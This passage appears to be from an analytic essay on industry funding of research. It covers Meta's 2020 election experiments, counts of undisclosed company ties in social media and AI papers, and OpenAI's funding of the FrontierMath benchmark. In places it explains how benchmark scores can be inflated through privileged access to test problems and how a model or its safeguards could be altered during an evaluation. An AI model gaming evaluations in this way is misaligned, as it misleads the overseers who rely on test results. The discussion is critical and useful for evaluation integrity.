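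The volunteers were unusually heavy users. Those with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the new feed cut their time by about a fifth. It also changed what they saw on Facebook:

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
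| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | down 43% |

In the surveys, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much they dislike the other side), political knowledge or whether people said they had voted.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists several reasons for caution that the researchers themselves gave. The three-month study period may be too short, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected what those friends passed on. Michael Wagner added that an election campaign is probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarization.

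Bak-Coleman and colleagues object more broadly that polarization would build up over years of use, so researchers should not expect a few weeks without some feature to reverse it. An experiment on individuals also can't detect a change in society as a whole, since the people in both groups live in the same society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) likewise objects to using the Meta experiments to rule out effects on society.

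The other three papers were:

- **Reshared posts.** Guess, Malhotra and Pan also removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It reduced people's knowledge of the news and had no significant effect on polarization.
- **Like-minded sources.** Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They reduced the share of posts from sources with the user's own politics from 53.7% to 36.2%, and found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. The study was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations.
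- **Political segregation.** Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues ran no experiment but examined the political news that 208 million American users could have seen, did see and clicked on. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each step. Of the political news links that fact-checkers had rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers.

### How Meta described the results

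On the day the papers appeared, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (Clegg, 2023, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*).

The word "alone" makes this claim easy to defend, since few serious researchers think social media is the only cause of polarization. Michael Wagner told Hendrix that parts of the statement went beyond both the four papers and the wider research. The journal Science also objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner thought it was right to. Stroud and Tucker were more careful in their joint statement. They said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, but that they did not know why. They suggested it might be because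 the platforms had already been around for so long.

Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, which would have given reporters the company's interpretation first. Stroud and Tucker strongly objected, and Meta held it back. The academics also hired their own public relations team and refused to meet with Meta's. These precautions protected the papers, but no rule stopped Meta from describing the results as it liked once they were public. Many headlines interpreted the results much as Clegg had.

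### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment in Science alongside the papers. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", and said the academics could not have done them without Meta. But he did not think other companies and universities should copy the project, because it had produced "independence by permission".

The academics had control within limits that Meta set. Some wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether those reduced polarization or helped people believe true things. Meta refused to let them design anything that would require new ways of running Facebook, so they could study existing features or the effect of removing them, but not the alternatives that a regulator might want to know about.

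The academics also didn't know all the data Meta had, as its own staff did. The lead researchers on one of the Science papers asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, an academic said the network data would have been nice to have, and a Meta researcher replied that Meta could have provided some. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, which would make it hard for outsiders to get data they didn't know existed.

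Meta also influenced the order in which papers were finished. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing those papers first. Wagner told Science, in an interview that the University of Wisconsin-Madison republished as *Does social media polarize voters?*, that one could read this as an attempt to make the absence of large effects the main news. But the experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. The project could instead have started with its paper broadly describing the information on Facebook, which was a much bigger job. That paper's lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for a tenure application.

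Not all researchers can protect their independence by refusing payment. The American academics' universities could pay for research assistants and publicity. Wagner pointed out that researchers in many other countries could not afford to work on these terms, so a ban on company pay might leave the research to wealthy institutions.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

In September 2024, Science published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter in which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues questioned what the chronological feed experiment had measured. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Many of these changes made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The 2023 paper did not mention them.

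The experiment needed its comparison group to represent normal conditions, but that group had the algorithmic feed, and Meta changed how the feed worked partway through. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election, during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. The 24% fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on election day, so it covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused that fall, the normal algorithm would have shown about 68 such posts, and the gap would have been 32%. If the fall had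 covered all 91 days, the figures would have been about 78 posts and 22%.

Both estimates assume that the changes caused the whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and that a surge in election rumours could have distorted their estimate. Even with the larger correction, the algorithm would have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as big.

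It's less clear what the changes mean for the polarization result. If Facebook's normal algorithm divides people more than the emergency version did, replacing it at a calmer time might have reduced polarization. Bagchi and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on people's attitudes. Their letter shows that the experiment was a weaker test of Facebook's normal algorithm than readers had thought, but not that its result was wrong.

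Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. In a later paper, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), they and other members of the project wrote that, as far as they could tell, Meta had not significantly changed how it ranked posts during the election period. They described the emergency measures as content moderation, which covers decisions to remove, label or limit particular posts. A post that Meta removes disappears from both kinds of feed, which would leave the comparison fairer than the letter implied. But a measure that only moves a post down the algorithmic feed would not move it down the chronological one.

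The same paper identifies October 9 to December 10, about two-thirds of the experiment, as a time of unusually intense moderation. In the two weeks before the election, views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero. But the paper also cites an earlier study that found one of the emergency measures, meant to promote credible news, had little effect.

Nobody outside Meta can settle the disagreement, because the company has not published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. The academics on the project had the final say over the text of their papers, but Meta did not give them the further details they asked for about its changes to the product they were studying. They had to piece together a timeline from leaks, news reports and other public sources.

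Science published the letter with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). The journal's editors wanted to give the paper's conclusions a more prominent caveat than a letter usually provides, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. They did not think at the time that the paper needed a correction. The journal published a correction from Guess (2024) that December, though it may have been about something else.

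Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's changes to putting temporary air filters on factories only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison describes the effect well but is unfair about the motive, since Meta had an obvious reason to fight election rumours whether or not anyone was studying it. Bagchi and colleagues make the more modest point that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its product just for the study, since the academics had to register their plans in advance but Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. AI evaluators have a similar problem if a company can adjust a model or its safeguards during a test without telling them.

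### Later papers

Clegg said in 2023 that the project would produce 16 papers. At least eight had appeared by May 2025, four and a half years after the election, two of them as working papers. In one of the working papers, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of removing political adverts from people's feeds.

In the most ambitious of the later experiments, researchers offered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users money to stay off the platforms. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and $25 to the rest to stay away for one week. Leaving Facebook made people less informed about the news, and leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarization.

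Whether the estimated effect on voting counts as significant depends on the statistical threshold. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result that large about 1.5% of the time, well below the usual cutoff of 5%. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would look important by luck. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to 7.6%, and they treated the result as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's own researchers had used a 10% cutoff in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. By that standard, the voting result would have counted as significant. The correction was good practice, so the criticism applies more to Meta's lenient treatment of benefits than to the joint project's treatment of harms.

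Another paper from the same experiment was less favorable to Meta. It found that people who left Facebook before the election reported feeling slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations on a scale of happiness, anxiety and depression. The improvement from leaving Instagram was not statistically significant.

### Access to data since the election

The project has put its code and data, with personal identifiers removed, in an archive at the University of Michigan. Researchers with approval from a university ethics board can apply to use the archive to study elections or check the published results. This is an improvement on most company research, but researchers can't use the archive to find problems that arose before Meta handed over the data.

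Access to current data has mostly worsened. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to follow public posts. It now offers the Meta Content Library, which covers public posts on Facebook and some on Instagram. The dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used had not been updated since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their analysis for the 2024 election. The European Union's Digital Services Act should give researchers a legal right to some platform data, but Bagchi and colleagues warn that it will help only if regulators enforce it properly.

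Tucker, who had led the Meta project, has since drawn attention to a way of running experiments without a platform's help. Allen and Tucker (2025), in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, write that experiments on a platform's features generally need its cooperation, which companies rarely give, and that later changes to the platform may make the findings out of date. They discuss a new method by Piccardi and colleagues that doesn't need the platform's permission. Researchers used it on X to change how much hostile political content people saw. People felt colder towards the other side when they saw more of this content and warmer when they saw less. The change was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer". The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that this was roughly equal to three years of natural change.

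### Findings, topics and criticism

The evidence on whether Meta's involvement changed the findings is mostly reassuring. Wagner observed the project for more than 500 hours and called the work trustworthy, and Meta did not block unflattering results about segregation and mood. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject a claim that the project gave Meta control over how variables were coded. The team did rely on Facebook's own software to estimate whether each user was liberal or conservative, but it checked those estimates against what people said about themselves. There is no way to measure a funding effect through a comparison like Oostrom's for drug trials, because nobody has run the same experiments on Facebook without Meta's cooperation.

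Meta had much more influence over which questions the academics could ask. The X experiment tested a new way of ranking posts by how hostile they were, and it found an effect on polarization that the Meta experiments had not. X is a different platform, so the results don't contradict each other. But academics on the Meta project had also wanted to try new ranking systems, and Meta refused, which may have created a selection effect.

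The academics were clearly willing to criticize Meta. Some had been critics of the company for years before joining, and Stroud and Tucker fought it over Clegg's statement. González-Bailón and Lazer, who led two of the project's papers, say it is a problem that companies have so much power over access to data. But most of the academics who led the first papers were senior and had taken none of Meta's money, and the company could not veto their results. We can infer little from their outspokenness about how a junior researcher would behave if the next project depended on the company's permission. In the 2024 paper, even this group complained only in a parenthesis that Meta had withheld details of the emergency measures.

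## What publication data show about technology company money

Meta's election project was a single collaboration. Measuring how common company ties are across a whole field requires counting them in hundreds or thousands of papers. The most careful count so far, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 papers about social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and four related journals. Readers could have found a tie to a social media company in 20% of the papers. But 49% had what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call a disclosable tie, which is funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that, by their reading, the journal's rules required authors to declare it.

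The gap between those two figures comes from where they looked. Researchers have four main places to look for ties, and each misses something:

| Source | Ties it reveals | Ties it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | Company employees among the authors | Grants, free computing power, past jobs |
| Funding and competing-interest statements | Whatever the authors declared | Whatever they left out |
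| Companies' public award lists | Winners of open grants and fellowships | Informal grants, gifts, consulting |
| CVs | Grants and jobs the researcher chose to list | People who post no CV |

Of the social media papers, 8% listed an author with a company affiliation, and 13% explicitly declared competing interests. Searching the whole paper, including the acknowledgements, showed company ties in 20%. The share reached 49% only when outside records were included.

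Affiliations are hard to count because records of authors' employers have gaps, which can limit a study's coverage and accuracy. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore took affiliations directly from the PDFs of conference papers. Funding statements can miss support given as computing power or access to a model, which makes up much of the support in AI. A few authors now report this support separately. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a disclosure checklist that covers free computing, past jobs at AI companies, shares in them and relatives who work for them. The paper used the checklist to report that a Swiss public grant had paid the bill of about $70 for using the models.

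Medicine has a better check in the US register of company payments to doctors, which covers payments above $10, according to *Tip of the Iceberg*. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* used that register to test the conflict-of-interest declarations of 247 American doctors who had published on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Companies had paid 149 of them more than $100 each, and 101 of those 149 had declared no conflict. Many of the undeclared payments were under $1,000, so some doctors may have thought them too small to mention. Technology companies publish no comparable register, so nobody can run the same test on people who study Facebook or ChatGPT.

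### Undisclosed ties in leading journals

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for years in which each of the 1,210 authors had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with their staff. They combined OpenAlex, an open database of publications, with the companies' own announcements of awards, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They counted a paper as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science.

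Of the papers, 227 included an explicit declaration of no competing interests, but 42% of those (about 95) had a disclosable tie. The disclosure rate did not clearly improve over time.

Critics may reasonably find this definition too broad. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie. A political scientist who had written one paper with a Google employee three years earlier would count, even if Google had provided no money or data and the new paper was about Facebook. The publisher Springer Nature, in its guidance *Competing Interests*, tells authors to declare funding, jobs, shares and personal or professional interests that could bias their work. The guidance lists earlier co-authorship as an example for editors but not for authors. So some of the 95 papers probably broke no rule that their authors would have recognized.

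A narrower definition would lower the 49%, but it would not explain why authors left ties undisclosed. Disclosed and undisclosed ties had a similar mix of collaborations, grants and jobs, which suggests that authors were leaving out funding and employment as well as co-authorship. If they had only assumed that co-authorship didn't count, the undisclosed ties would have been mostly collaborations.

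Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own declaration illustrates how easily small ties build up. One of them was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and Microsoft had given their research centre funding and computing credits. They did not release their data on other researchers because they could not anonymise it, so outsiders can't easily check how they classified a particular paper.

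### A small group with most of the support

Disclosable ties appeared in 49% of papers but among only 21% of authors. The share of papers can be higher because most papers have several authors and one author's tie is enough to count the paper, and because authors with ties tend to publish more in these journals. Meta had ties to 14% of authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured how widely the companies spread their support by counting "company-years". A researcher whom Meta and Google both supported for three years would have six. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total, or about ten company-years each, while the other 90% averaged about 0.3.

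The most prominent researchers were also the most likely to have company ties. Authors with three or more papers in the sample probably had one, and almost everyone with six or more did. This could be because company support helps people build careers, or because companies seek out scientists who are already well known. People who publish a lot also have more co-authors, so they are more likely to have worked with a company employee at some point.

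Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the others. Scientists cited them more, and they appeared more often in news stories, policy documents and Wikipedia articles. Better data, company publicity or well-known authors could explain this.

### Editors and reviewers

Editors also shape what a journal publishes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who were editors for 167 of the papers, and found that 34% of them had at least one tie to a company. Editors with recent ties handled 35% of the papers, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties.

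Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with company ties were by those editors' own recent co-authors, though this was only a handful of papers. They found no such cases among editors without company ties. Springer Nature's guidance gives recent co-authorship as a possible reason for an editor to step aside.

Most peer reviewers are anonymous, but 82 had agreed to let the journal name them. About 30% of those 82 had ties recent enough to require disclosure. They may have disclosed them privately to the editor, but journals rarely publish what reviewers declare.

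Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. This figure is less worrying than it seems, because so many people work on each paper that even rare ties would affect a large share of papers. If each paper involved seven people and each person had only a 10% chance of a tie, 52% of papers would have at least one. The estimate also assumes that reviewers who agreed to be named are typical of those who did not. The figures for editors are more worrying, because one editor can decide whether a paper is published.

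### What the editors' CVs revealed

Bak-Coleman and colleagues used the editors' CVs to test their own method. For every year in which a company had funded an editor, they checked whether published funding statements or public award lists would have revealed it. These sources revealed the funding in only 14% of those years (with a plausible range of 5% to 25%). Meta accounted for 61% of the years that were missed and Google for 32%.

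Suppose Meta funded a professor every year from 2014 to 2020. At a 14% detection rate, public records would show about one of those seven years. If that year were 2014 and the professor published in Science in 2020, the search would find no funding within the journal's five-year period. The paper would count as independent even though Meta was funding the professor at the time.

The 49% is probably too low for this definition of a tie, but nobody can say by how much. It can't be corrected by multiplying it by seven, because the 14% is a share of funded years, and many of the missing years probably belong to people whose other ties already placed their papers in the tied group. The 14% also covers only funding. Collaboration was the more common kind of tie, and publication databases record it much better because company employees are named as co-authors. CVs also have gaps, and none of these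 sources reliably shows shareholdings, consulting or unrestricted gifts.

Any count of AI papers that relies on acknowledgements will have the same problem.

### Fewer ties in research on platform design

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics, using a program that groups papers citing the same earlier work. If companies had no preference among topics, about half of the papers in each should have had ties to them. Mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis roughly fitted this pattern. Research on why people share misinformation, which often consisted of experiments with false headlines, had more ties than expected. Research on platform dynamics, such as how the structure of a network affects what spreads, had fewer.

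This looks like a selection effect, because studies of misinformation sharing tend to focus on users' choices, while studies of platform dynamics are more likely to fault the product. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but about half as many citations per paper. Company support may have kept the less influential topic larger than it would otherwise have been.

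The mental health result is harder to explain as a company steering research away from trouble, because harm to teenagers is among the most damaging accusations Meta faces and such a company should have avoided that subject too. It might instead support less threatening studies within the subject, but the analysis was too coarse to detect that. The lack of ties in platform research also has a possible innocent explanation. Companies seldom share data about how their systems work, so researchers who study those systems may have learned to manage without company help.

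These findings do not measure whether funding affects conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not check whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies. Barnes and Bero had done a similar check for reviews of passive smoking.

### Company money at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where disclosure has been even rarer. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searched more than 10,000 conference papers and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in three. Yet roughly 15% to 20% of the papers written entirely by academics acknowledged industry in some way. In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company, according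 to *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023).

Later studies are larger and cover AI research more broadly. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg examined the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology and found at least one company author on 28%. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.7% of all the papers had company authors but no academic ones, so the growth is mostly in joint work. The field's main association did not require authors at its conferences to declare conflicts of interest.

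Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used a database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements to study 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies funded 10% of the papers, public bodies and charities funded 51%, and 39% named no funder. In language technology the company share was 11%, about a third of what Bosten and Kleinberg found at the 2022 peak by counting authors' affiliations. The two figures can both be right, because a company that employs an author may not give the project a separate grant to acknowledge.

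The share of papers with company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies had begun to publish more on their own websites and on preprint servers, so the decline may reflect a change in where papers appeared rather than in how much companies spent. Their data also end around the time ChatGPT came out and omit NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to company funding in 2026.

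The median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for those that named no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas also measured "citation preference", which compares a group's share of citations with its share of papers. By 2021, leading AI papers were citing company-funded work more than its share of papers would predict. Companies release software and datasets that thousands of people use, and users usually cite the paper that introduced them, so more citations need not mean that the research was better or that its conclusions had more influence.

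Two of the study's statistics exaggerate the connection between funding and citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding. They appear to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method favours the smallest group. They also found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and concluded that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, or less than 2%.

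The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers tend to cite one another. But they cited one another only 2 percentage points more than papers in general cited them. Papers with public funding and papers with no named funder each favoured their own group more strongly, so on this evidence company-funded researchers were the least insular of the three groups.

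### What companies and universities study

Companies and universities may also work on different safety problems. Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches. None was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, though academics and nonprofits had begun to explore the subject.

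Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

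Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, slightly more than the 12% from universities. The company papers concentrated on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended, and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products already in use, because only 4% of company papers dealt with subjects on a list of high-risk topics.

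The figure for universities was 6%, so they hardly studied these subjects either. Dividing the number of papers on each subject by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
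| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Companies published much less on misinformation and medicine, about the same on persuasion and auditing, and twice as much on errors. That fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that also improves their products, since customers want accurate chatbots. But most of the company figures depend on fewer than ten papers. Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and their keywords for behaviour included "reward hacking", a technical problem in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. It has little to do with persuading users.

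They also left out system cards, the reports companies publish about the safety of new models, where some of the missing work may appear. OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly used these reports to describe tests that they never turn into papers. But a system card rarely gives outsiders enough detail to check a result.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief that the greatest dangers come from the model itself, an idea they trace to the philosophy of existential risk. The second explanation doesn't involve money, since a researcher sincerely worried about human extinction might study alignment rather than copyright regardless of who funded the work.

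This study compares company employees with university employees, so it cannot show what happens when a company funds a university. Some of the academics may have had company grants. If those grants drew them towards alignment, the two groups would look more alike, and the comparison would understate the companies' influence.

### The missing count for AI safety

No published study appears to have counted how many AI safety or alignment papers received company money, though several have measured the field in other ways. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research and had grown by 312% between 2018 and 2023, and it broke the papers down by country. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers partly by using a list of organizations that included Anthropic, Google Research and Meta,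 so the number of company papers in its collection would mostly reflect which organizations were on the list.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to answering the question. It used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

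A second search covered known safety organizations named in affiliations and acknowledgements. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper was counted twice, the three companies would account for only about 10% of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, which suggests that its staff often joined projects run by others.

The funders in the results were charities. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, was credited in 120 papers, and the next most common charity in 10. There is no matching figure for company grants or model credits. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and it covered only conference papers, not the reports and blog posts in which many safety researchers publish. The 10% figure for the three companies is therefore a rough guide to how often their names appear on conference papers, and very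 weak evidence about their funding.

Affiliations are also unusually hard to interpret in safety research because people move around so much. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by two social scientists, mapped who wrote 200 well-known safety papers. Fewer than 10% of these researchers had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the best-connected quarter, and most of them had changed sector in mid-career. The companies' own researchers wrote mainly with each other. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships that use mentors from companies, and a fellow may still list a university as their employer. A count of affiliations would then record the paper as academic, even if someone at Anthropic had supervised it.

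Researchers could fill much of this gap with fairly little effort, because the data and code behind the conference count are public. They could search the acknowledgements of the 2,328 papers for company grants and free model access, then check a random sample of authors' CVs to estimate how much the search had missed. This would still give only a minimum figure, but none currently exists.

### What it would take to show cause

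A better count would still not show that money changed anyone's research. If safety researchers with OpenAI grants published more on alignment and less on regulation, OpenAI might have changed their interests, or it might have chosen people who already preferred alignment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations for social media research either. Both could skew the field in the same way, but a firewall that protects grantees would only help prevent OpenAI from changing their interests. Offsetting its choice of grantees would require other funders.

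Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following the same authors before and after they join a company. Researchers could do the same with grants if they had a comparison group. Suppose 30% of a group's papers examined harms from company products before its members received company money, and 20% did so afterwards. If similar researchers without the money went from 30% to 25% over the same years, half of the fall was probably a general trend, and the money might explain the other 5 percentage points. Even this comparison would not prove that the money caused the difference, because people may decide to change subject before they apply for a company's grant.

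Comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it would deal with most of that problem, since both groups wanted the money and reviewers rated them about equally. The company would have to release all applicants' scores. Better still, a funder with more good applicants than grants could choose among them by lottery, much as Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned factories to a new audit system. Assessors who did not know who had won could then code each researcher's later papers for topic, conclusions and criticism of the company. An AI company that wanted to prove its grants came without influence could set up such a lottery at little extra cost.

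## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

Many of these counts rely on acknowledgements, but a contract can forbid researchers from naming their funders. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems. Epoch did not mention OpenAI in the first four versions of its paper, but in the fifth it thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch posted that version on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had far outscored earlier models on the test.

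FrontierMath measures a model's capabilities, not its safety. But the dispute over OpenAI's funding of it shows what can go wrong when a company pays for a test of its own products, especially if it also owns the questions.

### How the funding became public

More than 60 mathematicians worked with Epoch on the benchmark. Each problem has an answer, often a whole number, that a computer program can check. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at first, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI said that o3 had scored slightly over 25%.

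Many contributors still did not know who had paid for their work. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied with an apology, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch then set out the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

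- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission before the o3 announcement in December.
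- Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

Critics complained about late disclosure, OpenAI's privileged access to the problems, and a possibly inflated score. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

### Late disclosure

Epoch has admitted that the first complaint is fair. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding and its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Even the December acknowledgement did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

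The contract does not excuse Epoch's lack of openness with its contributors. Epoch told only some of them that an AI company was involved, and it did not name OpenAI. It had also asked contractors to sign non-disclosure agreements and avoid discussing the problems by email, to prevent leaks. A mathematician who followed these instructions could reasonably have assumed that no AI company would see the solutions.

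Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. People worried about AI risk may have thought they were helping to build a warning system, without realizing they were also giving an AI company a useful tool for improving its models. The contractor added that people often accept lower pay from a charity-funded nonprofit than they would from OpenAI. Even if OpenAI never misused the problems, contributors lost the chance to refuse or ask for more money. Nobody appears to have surveyed them, so it is hard to know how many would have done either.

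OpenAI may have wanted secrecy for an ordinary commercial reason, such as keeping its plans for o3 quiet. But the contract let OpenAI, whose models were being tested, decide when the public could learn of its role. A disclosure rule for paid evaluations would have helped only if it had applied before Epoch signed the contract.

### Privileged access

OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that this had "diminished confidence" in the benchmark results of OpenAI's models.

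The most obvious danger is that a company trains a model on the solutions, so that it reproduces the answers instead of solving the problems. Access can also inflate a score without any memorization. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any one of 180 problems. The best score among them will probably be about 31%, by luck. If the company releases that version and announces its score, the model will look better than it is, because it would solve only about 25% of new problems.

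Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3 or an earlier model, o1. That would rule out using the data to choose between versions of a model, as well as to train one. Outsiders can't check either statement. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because companies often train on test material without noticing, but a written promise would at least have given Epoch something to enforce.

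A better safeguard is a held-out set, a group of problems kept from the company so that evaluators can compare its model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Epoch also caused confusion about its held-out set. Besiroglu implied that a set OpenAI had not seen already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Epoch then revealed that OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

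The economist Paul Romer objected to this arrangement in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, writing that the proper test was how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. This is a strong objection, because a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them or train its model on similar ones. Epoch usually has to send the problems to a company's servers to test its model, so full secrecy is difficult. But if the company first saw the problems during the test, it would be too late to prepare that model for them.

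Epoch used a stronger safeguard for Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that are harder than the original ones (Tiers 1–3) and that OpenAI also paid for. Two of the 50 are public, and Epoch withheld both the problem and the solution from OpenAI for 20 of the other 48. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how a later OpenAI model did on the withheld problems and on the others.

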